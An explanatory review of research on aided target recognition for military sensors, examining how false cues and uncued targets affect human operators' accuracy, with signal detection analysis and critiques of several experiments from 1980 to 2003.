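# Accepted false targets and missed uncued targets in aided target recognition

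## What the cues are and how the two errors are measured

Aided target recognition (AiTR) is software that searches images from a military sensor for possible targets and shows them to a person, who decides whether each one is real and what to do about it. The sensor may be a thermal camera on a helicopter, a radar on an aircraft or a camera on a small drone. A cue is anything that draws the person's attention to a suspected target, such as a box on the screen, a highlight, an arrow, a tone or a vibration. Automatic target recognition is similar but involves no person, as when a missile selects its own target in the last stage of flight.

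Some cues fall on rocks, wrecks or civilians, and some real targets get no cue. These mistakes matter mainly because people often don't catch them, and a person working with cues can then perform worse than the accuracy of the cues would suggest.

Armies want the cues mainly because unaided search is slow. Warden, Wickens and colleagues set out the usual model in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023). Someone who checks n objects one at a time, at T seconds each, finds the target on average after checking half of them. The search therefore takes an average of a + nT/2 seconds, where a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. A correct cue cuts this to a + T. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, perfect cues cut the time to find an object in a room from 10 seconds to 5, including about 4.6 seconds for confirming and responding. The search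 is shorter only because the person doesn't look at the other objects, which is harmless as long as the cue is right.

### From sensor picture to mark

*Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) describes the processing. The software first removes noise from the image and corrects its orientation. It then picks out regions that might hold a target and compares them with templates or stored models of vehicles. It can then declare a detection. It may also classify the object (tracked or wheeled), recognise it (truck or tank) or identify it (an M1 or a T-72), with less success at each step. Template matching was the main method when Ratches wrote. Newer systems tend to use neural networks trained to find objects in images, but these too give each candidate a confidence score, and the display shows only the candidates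 that score above a threshold.

Real targets mostly score higher than clutter, but the two sets of scores overlap. Raising the threshold for marking an object therefore reduces false cues (marks on things that are not targets, such as rocks) but increases uncued targets (real targets, such as tanks, without a mark). Lowering it has the opposite effect. Reducing both errors requires a better sensor or a better algorithm.

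In *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation*, De Maio and Becker (1994) give figures for this tradeoff in a US Army and NASA helicopter simulation. One simulated system used a thermal camera alone, and the other combined the camera with radar. Each had a strict threshold, at which it marked 60 percent of the targets, and a lax one, at which it marked 90 percent. Moving from the strict to the lax threshold raised the number of false cues per scan from 0.6 to 4.5 for the combined system and from 3.6 to 19.8 for the camera alone. In a scene with ten targets, an aviator with the camera-only system could have four uncued targets and about four false cues at the strict threshold, or one uncued target and about twenty false cues at the lax one.

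De Maio and Becker set these values by design rather than measuring them. They placed decoys in the landscape (rocks, dead trees, wrecked vehicles, a cow), and the simulated software marked decoys with practically the same probability as targets. In effect, they made the system more sensitive by putting fewer decoys in the scene.

Engineers measure the trade-off in real software by running it on images in which they know where the targets are. They sort the marks from most to least confident and, going down the list, plot the share of targets found against the number of false alarms. The resulting receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, describes performance only on those images. Ratches warns that almost any change in the target or the background can change what the software marks. In 2011 he judged that AiTR was useful in uncluttered scenes but gave an unacceptable number of false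 alarms in cluttered ones, sometimes enough for operators to switch it off. That judgment is fifteen years old, but the trade-off applies to any kind of detector.

The choice of threshold depends on the consequences of each mistake. An uncued target may open fire first. A false cue takes time to examine, and a crew that shoots at it reveals its position.

The operator usually sees an opaque coloured box around the suspected target, according to *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), an experiment with US soldiers. The experiment compared this box with a soft glow around the figure. It also gave each civilian in the scene a one-in-three chance of being marked, to imitate the limits of current systems, so three or four false cues were typically in view at once.

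Much of this technology is still being tested. In an August Army release, *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, Lafontaine (2025) reports that soldiers tried AiTR on small drones during an exercise at Fort Irwin, and quotes the programme's lead as saying that it "has not yet been fielded". In February 2026, thirteen soldiers handled prototypes of FALCONS, a long-range scout sensor that is to include aided detection and recognition. *Soldiers Engage with Advanced Battlefield Sensor Prototypes* (Bortot, 2026) lists their feedback on handgrips, buttons and screen layout, but none on the accuracy of the cues.

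### Commission errors, omission errors and rejected true cues

A commission error occurs when the operator accepts a false cue as a target, for example, when the software marks a burnt-out truck and the operator reports it as an enemy vehicle. An omission error occurs when the operator misses a target that the software did not mark.

The terms "omission error" and "commission error" come from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka's work on automation bias in the 1990s, much of it concerned with cockpits. In their usage, people make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice without checking other information, or even though other information contradicts it. Warden and colleagues similarly describe automation bias as relying on a recommendation without adequately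 examining the raw data behind it.

The terms need some care when applied to target search instead of the cockpit. A pilot can often check an alert against a gauge, but a gunner has only the picture, which may be ambiguous, and people misread ambiguous pictures with or without software. Someone who misses a quarter of all targets when working alone will miss about a quarter of the uncued ones even if the cues have no effect. Only misses above that rate can be attributed to cueing. The uncued targets may also be harder than average, since a tank half hidden behind a ridge is difficult for both software and people to detect. A fair comparison therefore uses the miss rate for the same targets when the same people search without cues.

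In a rejected true cue, the software marks a real target and the operator overlooks or dismisses it. As with an omission error, a target goes unreported, but the remedy is nearly the opposite because the operator gave the software too little weight rather than too much. A study that reports only total misses combines the two errors. An operator can also accept a non-target that the software did not mark. This is a plain false alarm and does not count as a commission error, because the software has no direct part in it.

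Some experiments cannot separate the two errors. In the main study by Warden and colleagues, each search had one target and, in the cued conditions, one cue. For half of the participants, the cue was wrong on 17 percent of trials, marking some other object and leaving the real target uncued elsewhere in the room. A participant who followed a wrong cue accepted a false target and missed an uncued one in a single response.

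The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when the system gives a cue, from reliance, which is holding back when it gives none. Excessive compliance leads to commission errors, and excessive reliance to omission errors. A false-alarm-prone system, whose mistakes are mostly false cues, would presumably reduce compliance, while a miss-prone system, whose mistakes are mostly uncued targets, would reduce reliance. Researchers dispute whether compliance and reliance change independently.

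### Sensitivity and criterion

Error counts alone can mislead, because an observer can avoid missing targets by calling everything a target. Signal detection theory therefore separates sensitivity from the response criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well an observer distinguishes targets from non-targets. The response criterion, equivalent to a detector's threshold, is how much evidence the observer requires before saying "target".

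The formula for sensitivity is

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where "hits" is the proportion of targets accepted, "false alarms" is the proportion of non-targets accepted, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A proportion of 50 percent gives z = 0, 84 percent gives about 1 and 16 percent about −1. An observer who accepts 84 percent of targets and 16 percent of non-targets thus has a d′ of 2. So does a very cautious one who accepts 50 percent and 2.3 percent, and a very liberal one who accepts 97.7 percent and 50 percent. All three are equally good at telling the objects apart. They differ in criterion, for which the usual measure is c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]: 0 for the first observer, 1 for the cautious one and −1 for the liberal one.

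Cues can change an operator's criterion or his sensitivity. He may miss uncued targets because he now wants more evidence before reporting an unmarked object, a change of criterion that should also reduce his false alarms. Or he may have stopped looking where there are no cues, which lowers his sensitivity and does little to reduce his false alarms.

Calculating d′ requires knowing how many non-targets the observer could have accepted. These are easy to count in a set of 100 photographs, but nobody can count everything on a hillside that could be mistaken for a tank, so engineers report false alarms per scan, per square degree of view or per square kilometre of ground. These rates are useful for comparing detectors on the same imagery, but they cannot be converted into d′.

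### A worked example

In an invented example, 20 of 100 objects are targets. The system marks 16 of the targets and 8 of the non-targets. Working alone, the operator finds 75 percent of targets and accepts 5 percent of non-targets. We assume that the operator confirms all 16 marked targets when the cues are on.

If this operator checks everything else exactly as well as when alone, he finds 3 of the 4 uncued targets, for 19 targets in all, and accepts 5 percent of the 8 false cues, or 0.4 on average. A more credulous operator who finds only 1 of the 4 uncued targets and accepts half of the false cues ends with 17 targets, 3 omission errors and 4 commission errors. He would have missed one of the 3 omitted targets without any cues, so the cueing accounts for the other two omissions.

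There are also 72 unmarked non-targets. If both operators accept 5 percent of these, that adds 3.6 ordinary false alarms each, and the full accounts are:

| | Targets found (of 20) | Non-targets accepted (of 80) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 15 | 4 | 2.32 |
| System alone, every mark accepted | 16 | 8 | 2.12 |
| Careful operator with cues | 19 | 4 | 3.29 |
| Credulous operator with cues | 17 | 7.6 | 2.35 |

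This result depends heavily on the assumption about confirming marked targets. If the careful operator confirmed only 75 percent of them, his usual rate, he would reject 4 true cues and finish with 15 targets, the same number he started with.

The example also shows why "reliability" needs a definition each time it appears, since an experimenter could accurately describe the same cues as 88, 80 or 67 percent reliable. The system classifies 88 of the 100 objects correctly and marks 80 percent of the targets, and 16 of its 24 marks, or 67 percent, are on targets. The last figure falls steeply when targets are rare.

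### Three yardsticks for the pair

The most natural comparison is with the unaided baseline, the same people's performance on comparable scenes without cues. This shows whether to switch the cues on. Aided performance can also be compared with that of the system alone, counting every mark as a target and everything else as clear. If the person and system together do worse than the system alone, their results would improve if the person accepted every mark and added none.

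The third yardstick is the best statistical combination of the two judgments. Suppose that the person and the system each arrive at a score for every object, that the scores vary equally for targets and non-targets, and that their errors are independent. The best procedure is then to weight each score by its own d′ and add them up. The average total for targets exceeds that for non-targets by d′(person)² + d′(system)², while the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the same quantity. Dividing one by the other gives

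d′(pair) = √(d′(person)² + d′(system)²)

A person at 1.5 and a system at 2.0 could together reach √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5.

Real pairs can fall short of this for reasons other than operator error. The system's and operator's errors are seldom independent, since a wreck that the software classifies as a tank is likely to look like one to the gunner. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores, the best possible d′ in this case drops from 2.5 to about 2.1, hardly better than the system alone. Most displays also show only a mark or no mark and discard the underlying score. If the system in the example gives only yes-or-no marks at a neutral threshold, and half of the objects are targets, the pair's best possible d′ is about 2.3.

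An operator can also beat the formula. It gives 3.14 for the invented operator and system, but the careful operator scored 3.29 because the example assumes he confirms every marked target while accepting only 5 percent of the false cues. That is better judgment than he shows alone. Something similar can happen in practice, since a cue may draw the operator's eye to a place he would never have looked. The formula combines two fixed judgments, so it leaves out any improvement in one of them.

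The credulous operator finds more targets than the system alone and has fewer false alarms. Compared with the unaided baseline, he finds two extra targets but accepts nearly twice as many non-targets, and his d′ barely changes (2.35 against 2.32). He performs far below what combining the two judgments could achieve. The same data would make these cues look successful to a developer who reports only detection rates and unsuccessful to a critic who reports only false alarms.

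The simulation by De Maio and Becker shows this problem. Twelve Apache aviators built lists of targets, either by searching with the thermal camera themselves or by reviewing what one of the two aided systems had found. They exposed the helicopter to the enemy for an average of 258 seconds when working manually, but only 37 to 61 seconds with the aided systems, because the machine scanned the area quickly and the aviator could review the pictures from behind cover. Accuracy did not suffer, as the aviators missed only 42 of 3,095 targets, with no difference between systems. These are excellent results against the unaided baseline, but the total time to finish the list improved less. It fell by about 20 percent with the combined system and not at all with the camera-only one, where the aviators had many more false cues to reject.

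Aviators with aid may not search thoroughly for targets that the software missed, a risk the totals don't show. More than half of the targets missed with aid had never appeared on the aviator's screen. The display showed up to 18 detections as small cut-out pictures, and to find anything else the aviator had to step through as many as 92 frames. Few did so thoroughly. In the sample scans that De Maio and Becker print, aviators with aid looked at roughly 50 to 100 square degrees of an assigned 270, while those searching manually covered 150 to more than 400. The limited search did little harm in scenes where hot vehicles stood out sharply and the targets were close together.

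Aviators accepted slightly fewer false targets with the combined system than with the other two, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because they had fewer chances to make the error. Scenes with the combined system held one or five decoys, while every manual scene held 22.

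## Air Force radar imagery with four cue boxes, 1997

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers, which can drive off within three to five minutes of firing. There was no evidence afterwards that coalition forces had destroyed any of them. The US Air Force therefore wanted software to point out likely launchers on the radar display of its F-15E fighter. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), tested whether such cues help. Observers viewed the same images, taken from real radar flights, with and without cues.

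Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that an aircraft collects along its flight path into a picture of the ground. Vehicles show up as bright spots, but so can trees. Aircraft collected the images in 1995 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where the test team had parked a real Soviet Scud launcher, about 43 feet long, with two other vehicles. The team included a German MAN truck to cause confusion. It was about 30 feet long and had the same number of axles as the launcher and a similarly placed engine. The third vehicle was a smaller Soviet Zil communications van. Each pixel covered about 4 feet, so the launcher was only about ten pixels long.

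The vehicles stood at three sites: open ground, a road beside a line of trees, and an area of scattered bushes and small pines. The last site had the most clutter, although the researchers called it "sparse".

The observers were twelve volunteers from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. None had operational experience with radar, though nine had taken part in earlier experiments with similar images. Each viewed the same 180 images twice, in separate blocks, once with four white boxes on each image and once without. Every image contained the launcher, and observers had to click on it. A click within 10 pixels of its centre counted as correct. Observers then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They could click outside the boxes and could also switch the boxes off.

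There was always a launcher to find, so one wrong click could be both a commission error and an omission error, as in the room search by Warden and colleagues.

### How the detector chose the boxes

The detection software was designed with three stages. The first, a constant-false-alarm-rate detector, scored how strongly each point in the image stood out from its surroundings. The second grouped neighbouring high-scoring pixels into regions. The third was meant to classify these regions, but it lacked the training images it needed, so the experiment went ahead without it. The boxes therefore marked whatever stood out most on the radar, which could be a launcher or a pine tree.

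The first two stages found from 0 to 51 regions in an image. See and colleagues discarded any that came from corner reflectors (metal markers that return a strong echo), then kept the four with the highest scores. They stopped at four because they took earlier studies to show that operators would not tolerate more than four false cues.

They then selected images to fill three groups of 60 trials. The boxes missed all three vehicles in one group, covered the launcher and the MAN truck in another, and covered all three vehicles in the last. Any remaining boxes fell on the background. The researchers chose to leave the launcher uncued in a third of the trials, so that share does not measure how often the detector would miss a launcher in service. The 180 trials came from only 98 images, 11 of them mirrored copies, so many appeared more than once in each block.

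See and colleagues report a hit rate of 67 percent for the system, because a box was on the launcher in two-thirds of the images. Counted per box, 120 of the 720, or 17 percent, were on a launcher.

### The same accuracy, with more confidence

Over the full set of images, the cues changed neither accuracy nor speed. Observers located the launcher in 79 percent of images both with and without boxes, and their correct answers took 5.5 seconds with boxes and 5.4 without. This comparison is sound because the same people saw the same images in both conditions, and the researchers balanced the order of the two blocks. They also report a d′ of 1.8 in both conditions, but they calculated it from the percentage correct, so it isn't separate evidence. The calculation also assumes that observers were choosing among the three vehicles, when they could click on any bright spot in the scene.

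Observers' confidence rose from 4.1 without cues to 4.4 with them. Most of the rise came from the hardest site, the scattered pines, where confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 while accuracy went from 63 to 62 percent. On open ground, where observers found about 95 percent of the launchers with or without cues, confidence stayed at about 5.

See and colleagues treat the extra confidence as a benefit, arguing that confident operators are preferable to equally accurate ones who doubt themselves. That is debatable, because a commander will presumably act sooner on a confident report of a launcher, and in the scattered pines the surer reports were wrong just as often. Observers may have been too hesitant without the cues, but a six-point rating can't show this because it doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

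Operators liked similar boxes in flight. Riegler, Stewart and colleagues (1998), in *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense*, questioned four crew members who had used them aboard JSTARS, a radar surveillance aircraft, to look for missile launchers. The crew rated the boxes' effect on situational awareness at 4.75 on a scale where 5 was the best score. Two commented that the boxes helped them find real and potential targets quickly. The evaluation did not measure accuracy, and the Wright-Patterson result is a reason not to infer it from ratings like these.

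### Whether the false cues did harm

In an unplanned analysis, See and colleagues then grouped the cued images by what the boxes covered and compared each group with the unaided condition. The table shows the percentage of launchers that observers located.

| Boxes in the image | Open ground | Treeline | Scattered pines | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 180 images) | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
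| Four, all on background | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Launcher and MAN truck, two on background | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| All three vehicles, one on background | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

When every cue was false, observers scored 71 percent, eight percentage points below the unaided average. See and colleagues conclude that in such cases "performance is worse than if no aiding had been provided at all". The claim also appears in the abstract of the conference version, *Aided and unaided operator performance with synthetic aperture radar imagery* (1998).

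But the 71 percent comes from 60 trials and the 79 percent from all 180, and the 60 were not a random sample. In each of their images, at least four things in the background stood out more strongly than the launcher. This is likely to happen when the launcher has a weak echo or the trees around it have strong ones, and people would probably struggle to find that launcher too, with or without boxes.

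Without cues, observers might have found 71 percent of the launchers in those 60 trials, 80 percent in the next 60 and 88 percent in the last, an average of just under 80 percent. If everyone then ignored the boxes when they were added, the right-hand column of the table would look almost exactly as it does, even though the cues had no effect.

The results at individual sites suggest that the groups differed in difficulty. On open ground, observers found every launcher when all the cues were false, but only 86 percent when all three vehicles had boxes. By the report's method of comparison, false cues helped there and correct ones did harm. In the scattered pines, observers found 53 percent of launchers when the boxes covered the launcher and the MAN truck. That is ten points below the unaided average for the site, and hardly better than the 51 percent they found when every box was wrong.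 A box on the launcher seems unlikely to have made it harder to find, unless the box on the truck beside it misled observers, and that group could easily have contained harder pictures.

On open ground with all three vehicles marked, the standard deviation between observers was only 3 percentage points, less than the 5 points a single trial was worth. Nearly every observer must therefore have missed about three of the twenty trials. They probably missed the same three, and because images repeated, those trials may have included fewer than three different images. Three misses in 60 trials would give a score of 95 percent, which is what observers scored at that site without cues.

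*Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) reports a later Air Force experiment that varied the number of similar-looking trucks in 1,560 simulated radar images but did not test cueing. The trucks made no difference to accuracy, but heavy clutter and the launcher's orientation did. The ten operators had lower sensitivity, took longer and felt less confident when the launcher was head-on or tail-on to the radar. The 1997 images also ranged from tail-on to head-on views, so the viewing angle may have made some launchers harder for both the detector and the observers.

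These results do not prove that the false cues were harmless. The average was the same with and without boxes over the same images, so any losses and gains from the cues must roughly cancel out. If the false cues did no harm, the correct ones gave no benefit either. If the false cues lowered the average by eight points in their 60 trials, the other 120 trials must have gained about four points on average.

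See and colleagues could have tested whether false cues reduced accuracy, because their observers had already searched the 60 falsely cued images without boxes in the unaided block. The report does not give a separate average for those unaided answers, so it contains no like-for-like comparison. At the open site, however, nobody missed a launcher when all the cues were false, so the false cues cannot have reduced accuracy there.

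The search times have the same weakness. Correct answers took an average of 8.3 seconds when every cue was false, compared with 5.5 seconds without cues, and in the scattered pines they took 14.5 seconds. Observers may have checked four wrong boxes before searching the rest of the picture, or the launchers may simply have been hard to find.

Observers may have made commission errors in the scattered pines. They did about equally badly there with every cue false and with boxes on the launcher and the MAN truck (51 and 53 percent). But with boxes on the launcher and truck, they were more confident (4.3 against 2.5) and their correct answers were faster (5.7 against 14.5 seconds). Perhaps they saw two boxes close together, looked no further and often picked the truck. This is a guess, because the computer recorded the position of every click but See and colleagues do not report where the wrong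 ones fell.

The 88 percent score with all three vehicles marked also has more than one possible explanation. See and colleagues suggest that people trust a system more when its mistakes are at least on vehicles. A simpler possibility is that three neighbouring boxes showed observers where to look. The researchers had told them to search for three bright spots close together, and the vehicles were generally within 150 feet of each other, less than 40 pixels in a picture 480 pixels wide.

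### Matched images in an Israeli experiment

Eckstein and Irvine (2001), in *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition*, argue that tests must separate the effect of the software from everything else that affects performance. An Israeli experiment with radar images did this by pairing every block of cued images with a block of mirror images without cues, which kept the difficulty nearly constant (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007, *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System on Image Analyst Performance*).

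The twelve participants were expert radar analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some of them targets, and the analysts marked every object they thought was a target. Red boxes served as cues. Cue reliability was the share of boxes on real targets, and the analysts knew before each block whether it would be 80, 50 or 33 percent.

| Cue reliability | Targets found with cues | Targets found without | Non-targets accepted with cues | Non-targets accepted without |
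|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 58% | 27% | 18% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 23% | 24% |
| 33% | 52% | 66% | 21% | 26% |

With the least reliable cues, analysts found 52 percent of the targets, against 66 percent in the mirror images. This is much better evidence than the 1997 report offers that people can find fewer targets with bad cues than with none. But the analysts also accepted fewer non-targets. With the most reliable cues, they found more targets and accepted more non-targets. Setter and colleagues infer that the cues changed the analysts' response criterion, making them readier to say "target" when they knew the cues were good and more cautious when they knew the cues were poor.

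It is uncertain whether the poor cues also reduced sensitivity. The researchers found no significant effect of reliability on the differences in d′, but their table gives those differences in the opposite direction from the differences in hits and false alarms, so the columns or the signs may be reversed. For the 33 percent block, the average rates give a d′ of about 0.87 with cues and 1.06 without, although a d′ calculated from group averages is only a rough guide. The results also do not separate cued targets from uncued ones, so the analysts may have rejected true cues, overlooked uncued targets, or both.

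Comparing cued detection with the overall uncued average can be misleading. Without cues, analysts found 58, 69 and 66 percent of the targets in the three sets of images, an average of 64 percent. Compared with that average, detection was four points higher with the 50 percent reliable cues and seven points higher with the 80 percent reliable cues. Compared with uncued detection in the matched images, the gains were zero and thirteen points.

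### How many false cues observers tolerate

The studies that See and colleagues cite for their limit of four do not agree. In an experiment by Fulkerson (1980), observers searched radar images for missile sites, depots, convoys or armoured battalions. The real target was always cued, along with one, four or eight false cues. Observers were faster and more accurate than without any cues only when there was a single false cue. Fulkerson concluded that up to four false cues were acceptable because the results with one and four did not differ significantly. This argument is weak, since the results with four false cues were not significantly better than those with no cues. In a questionnaire, observers said that more than four false cues distracted them and that too few were disconcerting.

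Jauer and colleagues (1986) recommended a stricter limit of one false cue per image after a simulation of radar targeting. Without cues, operators designated the correct target with a probability of 0.67. With cues, the probability was 0.93 when none were false, 0.90 with one false cue per image, and 0.67 with three. The difference between 0.93 and 0.90 was not significant. The conditions ranged from a low-resolution radar without cues to a sharper one with them, so better images may account for part of the improvement from 0.67 to 0.90.

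Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991), in *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, measured opinions instead of performance. Their participants viewed infrared images with symbols over suspected targets and rated how useful each system would be in combat. Sixteen simulated systems marked between 30 and 90 percent of the targets, with between 0.167 and 1.5 false cues per square degree of the scene. Only two systems were rated above 50 out of 100, and none much above 60. Those two marked 70 or 90 percent of the targets and showed no more than one false cue per display. In a second experiment, reducing false cues to 0.067 per square degree did not improve the ratings. At that point, marking more of the real targets was the better way to improve a system.

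Of these three studies, only Fulkerson's supports a limit of four. By Jauer and colleagues' figures, the four-box display had little chance of helping, because even when one box was on the launcher, the other three were false. See and colleagues found in their review, however, that observers generally did better with aid in other tasks, such as ship identification and the comparison of supporting information by Entin, Entin and Serfaty.

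A single limit on false cues seems unlikely to suit all displays. Three false cues in a picture with one target are a different burden from three in a picture with ten. The time available also matters. De Maio and Becker's aviators sometimes coped with far more than four false cues per scan, but rejecting them took time. Fulkerson's software always marked the real target, so his experiment could measure how false cues interfere with finding a marked target, but not whether people overlook an unmarked one.

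## Military observers who missed uncued targets, 1999 to 2003

Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens, human-factors researchers at the University of Illinois, ran a series of experiments to test whether cues make people overlook unmarked targets. They put a marked target and an unmarked one in the same scene. Most of the targets were ordinary ones that participants saw repeatedly. Occasionally a rarer and more important target, which was never cued, appeared close to an ordinary one. The researchers called this the unexpected target, although they told participants about it in the first experiment.

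*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) describes an early experiment with cues and recounts two earlier incidents that gave the researchers reason to expect trouble with see-through displays. In a landing task, pilots with flight symbols projected onto their forward view failed to notice an aircraft on the runway. In an Army trial of helmet displays, a squad missed an ambush target that appeared repeatedly, perhaps because the soldiers were concentrating on their chosen kill zone. The three researchers published a journal article on the work in 1999.

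### A nuclear device that no cue marked

The sixteen participants were eight civilians from the university and eight Army personnel, six of whom worked with the officer-training programme. Each sat in a small room with hilly terrain projected on the walls and searched three of those walls for targets. Head-tracked glasses added green symbols to the view, as a helmet display would.

Each ordinary scene contained one target, which was a tank, a soldier or a land mine. The system cued every tank, half of the mines and none of the soldiers. The cue was an arrow showing which way to turn, and a lock-on symbol replaced it when the target came into view. The cues were never wrong, so observers had no false cues to accept.

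One scene in ten also held a nuclear device, within 15 degrees of either a cued tank or an uncued soldier. The researchers made the device contrast more with the terrain than the other targets did. They placed it where a participant turning towards the tank or soldier would probably sweep past it, and told participants that reporting it was their top priority.

When participants found an object, they pressed a button, said whether a tank or soldier was friend or foe, and gave the object's compass bearing. The scene then went dark. Participants could report only one object per scene, so anyone who reported the tank missed the device. While searching, they also had to watch a bar grow across the display and press another button when it passed a marker.

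Participants found about 98 percent of the ordinary tanks and soldiers. They found the device in 72 percent of the scenes where it stood near an uncued soldier, but in only 53 percent of those where it stood near a tank marked by a perfectly reliable cue.

Mines provide the cleanest comparison because the same object appeared with and without cues. Participants found cued mines much sooner, but the cues made no significant difference to how many they found. Accuracy had little room to improve, since participants found nearly all the ordinary targets.

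Soldiers and half of the mines were also uncued, but participants seldom missed them. Every scene contained a target, so participants had a reason to keep looking when no arrow appeared. They missed far more uncued targets when there was another target to report instead. They can't have inferred from a missing cue that a device was probably absent, because the system never cued devices. These omission errors therefore differ from reliance in Meyer's sense, where people don't respond because the system has given no cue.

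However, the comparison is flawed because the system cued all the tanks and none of the soldiers. The scenes with 53 and 72 percent detection therefore differed in the ordinary target as well as in the cue. A tank might have been easier to spot than a soldier even without an arrow, in which case people would have reported it before noticing the device. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that they never compared tanks and soldiers without cues. They could have avoided the problem by placing some devices near cued mines and others near uncued mines, but no device appeared with a mine.

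### Cues that were right three times in four

In the next experiment, some cues were unreliable. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, asked 16 military personnel to look for camouflaged targets from a simulated unmanned aircraft. Half of them steered the aircraft, while the other half watched a route that an active participant had flown. All the participants also did a terrain-association task, which usually means matching the ground in view to a map. Some targets had cues, which were either 100 or 75 percent reliable, presumably meaning the share of cues that pointed to a real target. The simulated terrain had two levels of detail.

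The cues again helped participants find ordinary targets and drew their attention away from unexpected ones. When the cues were only 75 percent reliable, participants found more of the unexpected targets that appeared with a cued object. But the less reliable cues also helped less with ordinary targets, according to the journal version, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001).

Both changes make sense if people adjust to the quality of the cues. Someone whose cues have always been right can turn towards the marked object, confirm it and report it. Someone who knows that one cue in four is wrong has to inspect the marked object more carefully and, if it is a rock, search the rest of the scene. This takes longer, but they have more chance to notice something the system did not mark.

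The value of that exchange depends on how common and how important the unexpected targets are. In the 1998 experiment, one scene in ten held an unexpected target. At that rate, if all targets count equally, a rise of nine percentage points in the detection of unexpected targets makes up for a loss of only one point in the other nine scenes. A nuclear device matters more than a tank, which would justify a larger loss. Even so, making cues worse on purpose would be a strange way to get people to look around, because it also exposes them to false cues.

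The smaller benefit doesn't show how readily the participants accepted those false cues. Warden, Wickens and colleagues used only correct cues in a later headset experiment, *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, but they suggest two ways imperfect cues can lose their value. People may take longer to check each marked object, or they may follow the cue automatically and make a mistake when it is wrong. Either could reduce the average benefit, but only the second is a commission error.

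The effect of realism is harder to interpret. Yeh and Wickens found in 2000 that more detailed terrain did not directly affect trust in the display, but the 2001 article reports that it made people depend more on the cues when these were reliable. The two findings are compatible if people can depend on a system more without trusting it more. In her 2000 dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh attributes the effects to the targets being less visible in the detailed scenes. People who can't easily see a camouflaged vehicle have more use for an arrow pointing at it. If she is right, experiments with simple graphics may underestimate how much soldiers will depend on cues in real terrain.

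Steering the aircraft did not directly affect trust either. Yeh attributes the effects of steering to the attention it demanded, which altered performance when the cues were unreliable. Participants who were steering presumably had less attention left to check a doubtful cue. Soldiers in the field usually have other tasks too, so an experiment in which people only search may make false cues seem easier to catch than they are.

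### Imprecise cues and a sudden failure

James Merlo, an Army major, worked with Yeh and Wickens on cues that pointed only roughly at the target. *Head-Up vs. Head-Down* (Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, 2001) reports two experiments in which participants were asked to find, identify and give the bearing of targets hidden in terrain, using either a helmet display or a handheld one. The first experiment varied the precision of the cues, and the second added clutter to the display. Cues improved detection overall, but the benefit fell slightly once the error exceeded 7.5 degrees, which is about 13 metres to one side at a range of 100 metres.

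The cueing eventually failed without warning. On later trials, participants who had learned to distrust imprecise cues spread their attention more widely. Yeh and colleagues call this "undertrust", which suggests a fault, but it seems to have been useful here. These participants may also simply have been in the habit of looking around, because an imprecise cue leaves part of the search to the user.

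*Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) appears to give the fuller account of the same two experiments. Its main question is whether it is worse to clutter the soldier's forward view with symbols or to make him look down at a handheld screen.

### Attentional tunnelling or a shorter search

Yeh and Wickens explain the missed targets by attentional tunnelling, in which the cued place holds a person's attention at the expense of the rest of the scene. The idea came from cockpit research, where it had a slightly different meaning. *The Effect of Visual Location on Cognitive Tunneling with Superimposed HUD Symbology* (Dowell, Foyle and colleagues, 2002) uses the term for pilots whose attention locks onto the projected symbols while they neglect the view outside. A soldier who follows an arrow to a tank is looking at the view outside but neglects the parts of it away from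 the tank.

The 1998 experiment gives this explanation some support. The device was near the tank, stood out more than the tank did, and probably passed through the participant's view before the tank did. Participants still reported the tank in nearly half of these scenes, and looking in the wrong part of the room can't fully explain why.

But participants may have stopped searching when they found the tank. The 1998 rules encouraged this because the first report ended the search. A participant who wanted to give the device priority had to delay reporting a tank and keep looking for a device that usually wasn't there. Anything that helped people find the tank sooner would then reduce the number of devices they reported, even if it didn't affect their ability to notice one.

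Suppose a participant has a fixed chance per second of finding the device and another of finding the ordinary target, and reports whichever he finds first. To find the device first in 72 percent of scenes, he must find devices 72/28, or about 2.6, times as fast as uncued soldiers. To find it first in 53 percent, he must find devices 53/47, or about 1.1, times as fast as cued tanks. If he finds devices equally fast in both cases, dividing the first ratio by the second shows that the whole difference would follow from finding cued tanks about 2.3 times as fast as uncued soldiers. Cued tanks were much quicker to find, so this difference in speed is a serious alternative to tunnelling as an explanation.

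The race model also correctly predicts that people will report devices sooner near tanks than near soldiers, because they find the tank and stop searching before they would have noticed a device late. With these speeds, however, it also predicts that people will report a device near a soldier sooner than a cued tank on its own, and they took longer. This counts against the simplest version of the model, but it doesn't rule out early stopping in general, because a fixed chance per second of finding each target is a crude description of someone following an arrow.

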